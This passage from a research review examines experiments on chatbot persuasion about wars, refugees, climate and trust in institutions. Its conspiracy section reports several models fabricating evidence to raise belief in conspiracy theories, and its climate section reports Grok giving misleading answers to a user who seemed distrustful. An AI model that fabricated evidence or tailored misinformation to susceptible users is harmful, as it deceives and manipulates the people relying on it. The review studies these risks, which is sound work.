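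Walter found no clear effect on behaviour. At the end of the first survey, participants could open a newspaper article about the war or copy a message to send to their representative in Congress. Too few did either to show whether the two groups differed.

### Defence spending

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied views on a related issue, US military spending. Participants rated on an eight-step scale whether the United States should spend more or less on its military, exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, and then gave a second rating. One chatbot argued for cuts, another argued for increases, and a third discussed the subject without taking a side. The researchers intended all three to use the same accurate facts but differ in the values they appealed to. Both persuasive chatbots appealed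 to careful use of public money, one by presenting cuts as a way to reduce waste and the other by presenting a strong defence as essential spending.

| Chatbot | Average change in preferred spending (steps) | Difference from the neutral chatbot (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| For cuts | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| Neutral | −0.25 | |
| For increases | +0.18 | +0.43 |

People who talked with the neutral chatbot also ended up wanting somewhat lower spending, so the pro-cuts chatbot can't have caused the whole fall among its users. Compared with the neutral chatbot, only the pro-increase chatbot had a statistically significant effect, equivalent to about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In a simple before-and-after test, however, the pro-cuts chatbot had a significant effect and the pro-increase chatbot did not.

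Wise and colleagues also suggest that chatbots can backfire when they clash with a user's values, because about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts and over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases. Comparison with the neutral group makes a backfire effect look much less likely. Wise and colleagues class 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked with the chatbot for cuts as favouring increases, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral one. Among liberals, the share favouring cuts was slightly lower after talking with the chatbot for increases (11%) than after the neutral conversation (13%). Most of the liberals who "resisted" did not change their answer.

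The researchers describe the experiment as exploratory. A serious weakness is that they analysed only 336 of the 514 people they recruited, because the other 178 had connection problems, sent too few messages or did not finish. If people who disliked their chatbot's arguments were more likely to give up, those who remained would be easier to persuade than the original sample.

### Support for refugees

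A war can also affect opinion abroad through the people who flee it. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,358 people. Two of the experiments took place in Britain and one in Kenya, which hosts one of the world's largest refugee populations. They used a small open model from OpenAI to compare four kinds of conversation. In the first, the chatbot corrected misconceptions about refugees. In the second, it interviewed participants about their values, and in the third, it encouraged them to consider what refugees feel. In the fourth, it led participants through a role play in which they had to leave home or reach a border, and asked what they were thinking and feeling. A comparison group talked about cats and dogs.

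The role play had the largest effect on participants' willingness to support refugees. The table shows the effects of the role play and the corrections in the first two experiments, in points, relative to the conversation about pets. An asterisk marks a result that chance could easily explain.

| Outcome | Role play, Britain | Corrections, Britain | Role play, Kenya | Corrections, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
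| Willingness to support refugees | 9.7 | 1.1* | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| Support for refugee policies | 5.7 | 1.3* | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Perceptions of refugees | 3.9* | −0.4* | 4.6* | 4.6* |

The correcting chatbot in Britain responded to concerns that participants raised, whereas the chatbots studied by Hackenburg and colleagues could use any facts that helped their case. This may explain why corrections had a weak effect in Britain even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts and evidence persuade best. The corrections were also half as long as the role play, at six rounds instead of twelve, but the role play's effect on willingness to support refugees remained after the researchers adjusted for conversation length.

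Bashardoust and colleagues conclude that conversations can increase support for helping refugees without changing what people think of refugees themselves, but the evidence for this distinction is not strong. In Britain, the role play changed perceptions by an estimated 3.9 points, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points, so the true effect could be zero or almost as large as the effect on willingness to help. The researchers also measured perceptions on a five-step scale and the other outcomes on finer sliders, which may better detect small changes. If the distinction holds, it would be important for views of foreign nations, since a person might come to favour aid to a country without thinking better of its people.

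The third experiment tested whether the effects last. Two weeks after the role play, willingness to support refugees was 5.9 points higher than in the comparison group, and support for refugee policies was 9.6 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants had not rated their views before the conversation, so they could not anchor on an earlier answer, but this made the estimates much less precise. The 95% interval for policy support ran from 0.7 to 18.5 points, so the lasting effect could be negligible or very large.

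The evidence of lasting change is firmer on immigration. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,198 participants, some of whom talked with a chatbot that argued for immigration while others watched a video of a human advocate. When 3,412 of them answered again five weeks later, both the chatbot and the video still had an effect. The researchers could not distinguish the two effects at either time.

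These experiments measured how people want their own country to treat foreigners, which is different from how they view a foreign state. Someone may want to admit more Iranian refugees because they have a low opinion of Iran's government.

### American and Chinese labels on the same chatbot

If a government used a chatbot to influence people in a rival country, those people might discount its arguments once they knew where it came from. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this with 403 American adults in April 2026. Half read that they would talk with DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and half with ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Everyone actually talked with GPT-4o, which argued against their position for three rounds. They debated either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media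 makes people stupid.

Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's position. The label made no detectable difference, even though participants expressed less trust in the Chinese chatbot's intentions, but not its competence, before the conversation. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about 0.28 SD.

The 10-point shift is less reliable than the comparison between labels. The study had no group without a persuasive conversation, and its scale had no neutral option, so participants had to start on one side of the question. Some of the shift could therefore be the ordinary drift that complicates Walter's results. This drift should affect both labels equally, so it doesn't undermine the finding that they had similar effects.

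Liu and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions of the United States or China, so their experiment is not evidence on whether a chatbot can change those opinions. The topics, such as whether social media makes people stupid, gave a Chinese company little obvious reason to mislead Americans. Users might suspect a motive if the topic were trade or Taiwan, which the researchers say they did not test. That suspicion could matter, because people who saw ChatGPT as politically biased were harder to persuade in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, described earlier. A label may have little effect unless it gives people a reason to think the chatbot's maker has a stake in the argument.

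### How firm are opinions about foreign affairs?

Most people have never visited the countries pollsters ask them about, and can't check what they hear against their own lives as they can with rents or hospital waiting times. If they also have few settled opinions, a chatbot with plenty of information should persuade them easily. Some early research supports this view. The political scientist Gabriel Almond argued in 1950 that Americans' reactions to foreign policy were closer to passing moods than to considered opinions. In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy questions changed between interviews, almost as if they had chosen at random. The Massachusetts results in the previous section also fit, since a chatbot changed views of psychedelic drugs far more than views of Donald Trump.

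In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro later examined decades of American polls and found that opinion as a whole was usually steady, on both foreign and domestic policy. When it changed, it was usually in response to events and new information. This is compatible with Converse's result, because random changes by individuals cancel out in a national average. People can also form a view of an unfamiliar conflict from general beliefs they already hold about whether military force works or whether their country should stay out of other people's wars.

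Political leaders also keep opinion stable. Adam Berinsky argued in *In Time of War* (2009) that Americans form opinions of wars largely by following politicians they trust. Someone who knows nothing about a war may therefore still hold a firm position on it if their party has one. A chatbot might persuade this person briefly, but they will keep hearing from their party for months. When leaders change position, however, their supporters' opinions may shift much more than they would after any conversation.

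By the time of Walter's experiment, the war in Ukraine had been going on for almost three years, and support for Ukraine had become a partisan issue in the United States. Participants rated their certainty at about 76 out of 100, and liberals and conservatives started almost two points apart on the seven-point scale. A third of the people who talked with the moderating chatbot still moved towards the middle. So opinions on a war can change even when the country is arguing about it, but this experiment can't show whether they were easier or harder to change than opinions on tax or healthcare.

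The refugee experiments indirectly test the idea that personal experience protects people from persuasion. On a scale from 0 to 100, Kenyan participants rated their previous contact with refugees at 45 on average, compared with 13 in the first British experiment. If experience made opinions firmer, the role play should have moved Kenyans less, but it moved their willingness to support refugees by 12.6 points, compared with 9.7 in Britain. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the two samples differed in many other ways and 88% of the Kenyans were under 35.

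National identity could also make people resist persuasion. Liu and colleagues measured collective narcissism, a defensive belief in the greatness of one's nation that makes people sensitive to criticism of it. Americans who scored higher on it changed their minds less, regardless of whether they thought the chatbot was American or Chinese. The relationship was weak, and neither subject involved criticism of the United States. It might be stronger if a chatbot argued that the user's country had started a war or committed atrocities.

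The British data could provide a better answer if the 707 positions were sorted into foreign and domestic ones, to compare how far the same models moved people on each. Ideally, the analysis would also separate issues on which the parties had taken clear sides from those on which they hadn't, because an obscure treaty and a war that leads the news may have little in common beyond being foreign issues.

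If familiarity and leaders' cues do make opinions firmer, a chatbot should be most persuasive about conflicts that few people follow. But few people would ask about them, so the effect on national opinion would be small. The first days of a new war could be an exception, because many people have questions and politicians have not yet settled on a position. None of these researchers tested a chatbot at such a moment. Hruschka and Appel came closest to studying events as they happened, running their second experiment on 19 February 2025, the day after American and Russian officials met about Ukraine and nine days before the American and Ukrainian leaders fell out in public at the White House.

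## Can conversations change views on climate change and climate policy?

Conversations with chatbots have weakened people's doubts about climate change in several experiments, but there is little evidence that they increase support for climate policies. Changing someone's beliefs about the science should also be judged differently from changing their views on policy. More than 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is the main cause of global warming, according to PsyPost, and many people, especially Americans, underestimate how strong that agreement is. A chatbot that persuades someone of the scientists' view has corrected a mistake. There is no such consensus on whether a country should tax carbon, because the answer depends partly on who should pay and how much people alive today owe to later generations. Persuading someone to support a carbon tax is therefore political campaigning,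 even if all the chatbot's facts are true.

Researchers have measured whether people believe humans are causing climate change, how much it worries them, which policies they support, and what they do about it in their own lives. Someone may accept the science and worry about climate change but oppose a fuel tax because they drive to work.

### Answering people's own doubts

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 people had one. The most common reservations were that climate change has natural causes (15%), that the problem is overwhelming (10%) and that climate policies would harm the economy (8%). The researchers then randomly assigned people to talk with an LLM that tried to address their reservation, talk with an LLM about an irrelevant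 topic, or read a standard statement about the scientific consensus.

Conversations with the chatbot about climate made people substantially less convinced of their reservations, while the consensus statement did not. Both had small effects on general beliefs and attitudes about climate. The chatbot had larger effects than the statement, particularly on people's willingness to make sacrifices and their donations to a climate charity. Republicans' reservations also weakened, but less than those of Democrats and Independents. After a month, 35% to 40% of the chatbot's effect remained, about the same share as in the British experiments on other political issues.

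The main result combines correcting mistakes, such as attributing the warming to natural causes, with advocacy against views that may be right, such as expecting a climate policy to be expensive. A successful conversation with someone who felt overwhelmed might make them less worried but more willing to act. The chatbot also had an advantage over the consensus statement, which was the same for everyone, because it could respond to each person's doubt. Comparing the chatbot with a written answer tailored to each doubt would show how much the conversation itself adds.

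Hornsey and colleagues had a less encouraging result in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism* (2025). Conversations with ChatGPT reduced general scepticism about climate change, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later, according to Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*. The results may differ because the studies measured different outcomes. Czarnek and colleagues asked about the specific doubt the chatbot had discussed, whereas general scepticism rests on many beliefs, most of which one conversation would not cover. The comparison groups also differed. In the study by Hornsey and colleagues, the comparison group read a press release about a climate science report.

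Sceptics may not want such conversations. In an early study at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, people talked with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The more sceptical participants were disappointed with the conversation but supported the scientific consensus more afterwards, according to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*. In *Using Generative AI to Increase Skeptics’ Engagement with Climate Science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) addressed that reluctance by having AI reword the headlines of climate science articles, which made sceptics more likely to engage with them.

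### Knowledge, intentions and policy support

Remshard and colleagues recruited 1,201 Americans whom a standard questionnaire classes as "Alarmed" about climate change, and tested whether a chatbot could teach them which personal actions cut emissions most. One group questioned a version of GPT-4.1 that had a list of actions and their effects, and instructions to recommend effective ones that suited the person, so it would not suggest a heat pump to someone who rents, for example. Other participants questioned an ordinary GPT-4.1, searched the web without AI summaries, or did neither. Everyone then ranked 14 actions by their effect on emissions, said how likely they were to take them, and rated their support for nine climate policies.

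| Group | Average error in ranking (places) | Intention to take high-impact actions (1–5) | Support for climate policies (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 | 85.8 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 | 84.6 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 | 85.6 |
| No activity | 4.26 | 3.40 | 85.3 |

People who had used the climate chatbot still misplaced each action by four places on average, only a quarter of a place better than people who had done nothing. Their intentions were clearly higher than those of people who had searched the web, but did not differ significantly from those of people who had used the ordinary chatbot. The difference from people who had done nothing narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, only the climate chatbot increased both knowledge and intentions, which is a little stronger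 than these comparisons justify.

Remshard and colleagues found no sign that people intended to do more because they had learned which actions matter. Web users ranked the actions about as well as the climate chatbot's users, but did not plan to do more. The researchers caution that people often fail to do what they intend, and the study did not follow up to see who had changed their diet or bought a heat pump.

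Support for climate policies was the same in all four groups, within the margin of error. Participants who already rated the policies at about 85 had little room to raise their ratings, but a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the climate chatbot added at most about 3 points.

The chatbot talked about what individuals can do, so the experiment tested whether enthusiasm for personal action spills over into politics. It doesn't show that opinions on climate policy are unusually hard to change. In the British experiments, chatbots that argued directly for a policy did change people's views. A chatbot would probably increase support for a carbon tax more by arguing for the tax than by explaining the science or giving tips on saving energy.

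### Persuading sceptics and mobilising supporters

The first of the two petition studies by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used eight real petitions, including ActionAid's "Stop banks fuelling the climate crisis". Across all eight, a conversation with a persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points, and the results were fairly consistent from one petition to another. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on the petition's website, which takes more commitment than moving a slider to report an opinion.

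The researchers then compared 15 versions of the conversation, using different models and instructions. Versions that increased support for a petition more did not tend to increase signing more (the correlation between the two effects was 0.05). Because this comparison is between versions, it doesn't show that individuals signed petitions they disagreed with. A second study compared eight persuasion strategies and also found no clear relationship, but its effects on signing ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

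In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among people who had, which might explain why effects on attitudes and signing can differ. A chatbot could therefore persuade many climate sceptics but gain few signatures, or gain signatures from people who were already worried without changing any minds. If the same is true of climate, opinion polls would miss much of a chatbot's effect on a climate campaign.

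### Simulated people change their minds too easily

Researchers can save time and money by using LLMs to simulate participants. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tested this method on environmental persuasion in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*. They recruited 1,200 American adults, of whom 1,129 passed their checks, and created a simulated copy of each from that person's demographic details and attitudes. They also simulated 1,200 invented participants. Every participant, real or simulated, either read a persuasive text about climate change and plastic or had a conversation of up to five rounds with a chatbot. Some of these conversations were personalised.

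Among real people, the chatbots did no better than the text on almost every outcome, including belief in climate change, support for climate policies and pro-environmental intentions. Two small effects reached statistical significance, but the researchers ran so many tests that chance could easily have produced them. Because the text was itself persuasive, this comparison can't show that the chatbots had no effect. But real people's answers changed very little from before to after, while the LLM participants' answers changed a great deal. The table shows these changes, converted to a 0–100 scale.

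| Participants | Change in policy support (points) | Change in intentions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Simulated copies | +5.0 | +10.7 |
| Invented people | +10.1 | +18.7 |

The clearest warning about simulated participants comes from a question about how much single-use plastic people already used. A few minutes of conversation can't change past habits, and real people gave the same answers afterwards. The simulated copies' answers fell by about 21 points and the invented people's by about 17, as if the LLMs were giving whatever answer seemed to fit the conversation.

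Doudkin and colleagues found no support for the idea that simulations exaggerate every effect equally, which would let researchers scale the results down and still learn which message works best. For belief in climate change and for policy support, the strategies with the highest final scores among simulated participants tended to have the lowest among real people. With only four strategies, these correlations were not statistically significant, but they give no reason to trust a simulated ranking.

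The researchers had themselves used such a ranking to choose their four strategies from a longer list. After 15,000 simulated conversations, they dropped the strategy based on scientific information. In Britain, instructions to use facts and evidence worked best on real people, so the researchers may have dropped the most promising strategy. This could be one reason the chatbots did so poorly.

Papers can also cite simulated results as if they came from real people. Remshard and colleagues cite the study by Doudkin and colleagues as evidence that a personalised chatbot can weaken people's pro-environmental intentions. But that result comes from an analysis that pooled the real participants with about twice as many simulated and invented ones. When Doudkin and colleagues analysed the real participants alone, the personalised chatbot had no significant overall effect on intentions.

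Newer models may imitate people better, and the copies based on real participants were already more accurate than the invented people. But researchers can only find out how accurate a simulation is by also running the experiment on people. Simulated participants are useful for finding faults in a questionnaire or chatbot before a study begins, but researchers need human subjects to estimate how far a chatbot would shift public opinion on climate.

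### Could a chatbot argue against climate action?

All the climate experiments above pushed people towards the scientific consensus or lower emissions. Evidence from other subjects suggests that chatbots could also push the other way. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as lower it. PsyPost also describes research from Cambridge and Oxford in which brief exposure to climate misinformation, not from a chatbot, weakened trust in climate science.

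Data from the British experiments may already provide a more direct answer. The experiments used a balanced set of positions, including some on climate, so some chatbots probably argued against climate measures. Researchers could compare those conversations with the ones in favour.

Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to use only accurate claims made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but hardly affected its ability to refute them. The same safeguard might protect people from false claims about climate science, because the evidence so strongly supports human-caused warming. It would do much less on policy, because a chatbot could argue against a carbon tax using only true statements about heating bills and emissions in other countries, and another could argue for the tax using only true statements as well.

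### What chatbots say about climate

Audits of chatbots' climate answers also need to treat facts and policy separately. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2025) wrote that even Grok, whose developers have tried to make it fit their ideology, is "surprisingly consistent" at answering questions about climate change accurately. But accurate answers can still differ in emphasis. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* describes a reporter asking Grok about the threat from climate change on three occasions. Grok first called the threat serious but said its immediacy depended on perspective, then criticised "extreme rhetoric on both sides", and finally gave an answer that many scientists would accept. An audit that asks each question only once could therefore record an answer that isn't typical of the chatbot.

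*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on questions from a national survey of environmental attitudes in Germany. Nineteen models scored higher than the average German on both emotional concern and considered views about the environment, and only four scored lower on both. Both Grok models were among the six lowest. A model's size and country of origin didn't seem to affect its score. The differences from the German public were mostly moderate, with 22 of the 31 models falling within one standard deviation of the survey results.

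Whether that counts as a slant depends on what the answers are compared with, as the question about carbon prices shows. The researchers asked how much it should cost to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide, and most models gave a figure between €50 and €200. Permits in the European Union's carbon market sold for about €73 on average in 2025, so many of the models seem to favour a higher price than companies pay. But the German Environment Agency, where some of the researchers work, estimates the damage at €300 a tonne, and the same answers look low by that measure. Kunkel and colleagues also cite research by van der Ven and colleagues (2025) in which chatbots favoured gradual, technical solutions and avoided blaming powerful companies. A fact-check would miss this kind of slant, because each answer could be accurate and still leave out the more radical options.

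Chatbots also adjust their climate answers to the user. Kunkel and colleagues found that models' environmental attitudes shifted towards those of the kind of person the user claimed to be. *Confirming Our Biases?*, a 2026 audit of how models respond to users' stated beliefs, found that models contested sceptical statements about climate change 92% of the time in one version of the test, but only half the time in another.

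The campaign group Global Witness tested a subtler cue during the COP30 climate summit in November 2025 (*AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas*, 2025). Its researchers introduced themselves to Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI either as someone who trusted scientists and mainstream media or as someone who distrusted scientists, vaccines and Covid lockdowns. Without mentioning any views on climate, they then asked seven questions about climate change and the summit.

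Grok gave the trusting user reasonable information and recommended climate scientists. It told the distrustful user that "you'll feel policy pain long before any weather pain", and said the United Nations had forecast food shortages under net zero, but Global Witness could not find that forecast. ChatGPT also named some climate sceptics to the distrustful user, but stated the scientific consensus and warned that scientists dispute many of the sceptics' claims. Meta AI gave both users much the same answers.

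An organisation that campaigns on climate ran only a few of these conversations, so they can't show how often ordinary users get such replies. They are compatible with Hausfather's observation, since a chatbot can be accurate by default and still change its answers for users who seem sceptical. Misleading answers would then be most likely to reach the people already inclined to believe them. The contrast with Meta AI suggests that developers can avoid tailoring answers in this way.

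## Can conversations change trust in institutions?

Chatbots can change whether people believe damaging stories about institutions, but there is much less evidence that they change trust in the institutions themselves. Most of the relevant experiments are about conspiracy theories, which accuse governments, scientists or companies of secret wrongdoing. The experiments below that measured trust directly were about elections, and their effects were small, short-lived or absent.

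Trusting an institution means expecting it to do its job competently and honestly when you can't check for yourself. Surveys often measure this with a single general question, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). For example, *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a survey of chatbot users in China, asks people for their "level of trust in the Central Government". A single question doesn't show why people answer as they do. Those who report low trust may doubt that the government is capable, well-meaning or honest.

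Election surveys are more specific. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to ask voters how confident they are that their own ballot was counted as they intended, and then to ask the same about ballots in their county, state and country. The answers can differ because a voter may trust the poll workers in their own town but suspect fraud in a distant city.

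Belief in a conspiracy theory is a poor substitute for these measures. Someone who stops believing that the CIA killed President Kennedy has dropped one accusation against officials of the 1960s, and may trust today's government no more than before. Trust can also change when no conspiracy theory is involved, for instance if a chatbot describes a government more favourably in one language than in another, which the next section covers.

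### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

This line of research began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then had GPT-4 argue against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This was surprising because many researchers thought such beliefs met emotional or social needs, so evidence would do little to change them.

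In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans to find out why the conversations worked. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points, from 80.5 out of 100. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate or halving the length of the chatbot's replies, though the experiment was too small to detect differences smaller than about 6 points. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

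In the second experiment, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message tailored to the participant's reasons lowered it by 11.8. An unrelated conversation lowered it by 1.4. Most of the effect therefore came from reading a relevant answer, and the researchers suggest that people could be about as persuasive as a chatbot if they had comparable evidence. Few people do, because believers bring up so many different theories and details.

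The conversations also shifted the beliefs of people who might have been expected to resist. Participants with relatively low trust in AI moved by about 11 points, in an analysis that included the 2024 data. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the belief, the effect was about 7 points.

### Talking people into them

None of this shows that the evidence has to be true. In the 2026 study mentioned in the previous section, Costello and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. Participants then talked with a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. Except in the third of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. (An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people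 to believe conspiracies* (2026), covers only the first three experiments, with 2,724 people.)

The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and the share of the chatbot's supporting claims that a fact-checking model rated false when the chatbot was promoting a theory.

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
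| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the effects in the two directions were about the same size. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The last three models also shifted belief in both directions, and all of them shifted it further than GPT-4o did, perhaps because they wrote about twice as much. Making more false claims did not clearly make them more persuasive. The share of Claude's claims that were false was less than half of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief by more.

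Arguments against a false theory produced large changes in belief more often than arguments for it, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it, while arguments against it persuaded a smaller number to drop it almost entirely.

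The study had no comparison group that talked about something else, but that probably matters little, because in *Just the Facts* unrelated conversations barely changed belief. A bigger limitation is that everyone started out unsure, so the results don't show whether a chatbot could change the mind of someone who is confident that the Moon landings were real.

### Corrections

For ethical reasons, everyone who had heard a chatbot argue for a theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which another chatbot rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. With the ordinary GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below.

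So people had not become attached to their new beliefs, at least in the few minutes they had held them. But the correction was unusually good. It came immediately, addressed each false claim, and included an admission that the first chatbot had probably misled them. People misled by a chatbot at home may never get a correction, or may get one months later from an institution they have since learned to distrust.

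### Restricting a chatbot to accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whether it was promoting a theory or refuting one. As the table shows, this cut the effect of promoting a theory from 11.9 points to 4.6 and left the effect of refuting one almost unchanged. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately and describe its results as exploratory, but the difference is large.

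This chatbot had a smaller effect than the ordinary model for two reasons. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in that 15% of conversations. In the rest, it did argue for the theory, but had only about 64% of the ordinary model's effect.

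It managed this mostly with true statements. For example, a chatbot could tell someone, correctly, that the CIA secretly drugged unwitting people in the 1950s, and leave them to conclude that the agency is poisoning the water supply now. Institutions have committed enough real misconduct to make many false accusations seem plausible, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence would find no errors.

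GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, needed no such rule. Like the others, it was allowed to invent evidence, but it argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations. In 63% it argued against the theory despite its instructions, and in most of the rest it refused. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among the people it was told to convince. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this use, although three of the four companies had not done so. Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories is a narrow safeguard, however, since GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company, readily argued about immigration and the minimum wage in the experiments by Chen and colleagues described earlier.

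### What people would share

The last experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share each one. After participants heard arguments against the theory, the proportion willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. After they heard arguments for it, the proportion willing to post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but each of these increases could be due to chance.

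People may hesitate to put their name to a claim that could embarrass them, even if they now think it is probably true. These posts were imaginary, and people might be bolder with a real account and sympathetic followers. But if the pattern holds and a chatbot spread distrust of institutions, many more people could change their minds than change what they post, and researchers who tracked opinion through social media would underestimate the chatbot's effect.

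### An average across nine trials

Since the 2024 study, researchers have run enough similar experiments for an average to be useful. In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the first version of their AI Trials Observatory, which collects randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite its estimate that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD on average across nine trials.

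The Observatory is a living review, which means its authors keep searching for new trials, add them as they appear and publish updated versions. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* calls such reviews "continually refreshed summaries". An ordinary systematic review includes only studies found up to a certain date, so it begins to go out of date as soon as it is finished. A living review suits a field in which the models change every few months, but the 0.45 may change with each update and should be quoted with its date.

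The average looks much lower than the effects in the 2024 study, which were 0.79 and 1.15 SD. Some of the gap may come from which SD the change is divided by. These studies usually admit only people who already believe a theory, so their starting answers have a small SD. In the first *Just the Facts* experiment, the SD was 15.6 points before the standard conversation and 24.6 afterwards. The 10.9-point fall is therefore 0.70 SD using the starting SD and 0.44 using the later one.

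### Confidence in elections

Linegar and colleagues measured trust more directly, by testing whether AI could protect confidence in the 2024 US presidential election. They used "prebunking", or refuting a rumour before people come across it. In the two weeks before the election, 5,432 registered voters either talked with a chatbot or read an AI-written article. Some received material that refuted rumours about fraud or about dead people on the voter rolls, while others received material on neutral subjects such as planning when to vote. Everyone then read real published articles that spread the rumours.

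Prebunking reduced belief in the rumours, both immediately and about a week after the election, when the researchers questioned 4,385 of the participants again. It also raised confidence in the national election compared with the neutral material, but the researchers did not find an effect of that size in the follow-up. Partisan reactions to the result may have hidden a small lasting effect, since voters tend to become more confident that the count was fair when their candidate wins. The articles reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the chatbot did. The chatbot may have raised confidence in the election more, but that comparison is imprecise because only a tenth of participants got an article.

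An earlier trial, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), found that AI-assisted prebunking left confidence in the national election 0.19 points higher on a ten-point scale than no prebunking did, or about 2 points out of 100. Average confidence fell in both groups, from 6.69 to 6.52 with prebunking and from 6.62 to 6.25 without it, so prebunking prevented about half of the decline.

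In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied people who had already lost confidence in the 2020 US election. Most had voted for Donald Trump and believed that fraud had affected the election. In the first experiment, with 1,170 people, belief that fraud had changed the result fell 3.7 points more when an AI answered participants' specific reasons than when it only told them they were wrong. A second experiment found a similar effect compared with a conversation about cats and dogs.

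Participants in the first experiment also answered a question about whether votes would be counted fairly in the coming 2024 election. Giving them evidence made no detectable difference to their answers, even though they became slightly less sure that officials had stolen the last election. This is the clearest reason not to treat conspiracy beliefs as a measure of trust. The comparison was only with an AI that contradicted people without giving evidence, so both versions may have had some effect.

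Conway's *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (2025) also tested whether a short conversation could weaken belief in election fraud, but with 25 participants it could detect only a very large effect. Bigger tests are under way. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a field experiment around Brazil's October 2026 elections, in which people who doubt electoral institutions have short conversations with an AI on WhatsApp.

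Evidence about elections may not apply to courts, newspapers or health agencies, which don't have winners and losers on a fixed date. One relevant trial measured parents' intentions to vaccinate their children, which depend only partly on trust. Some parents talked with a chatbot about the HPV vaccine, which prevents several cancers, and others read official public health material. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*, the chatbot had no advantage over the official material. After 45 days, parents who had read the official material were more willing to vaccinate their children than those who had used the chatbot.

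### Could chatbots take the place of institutions?

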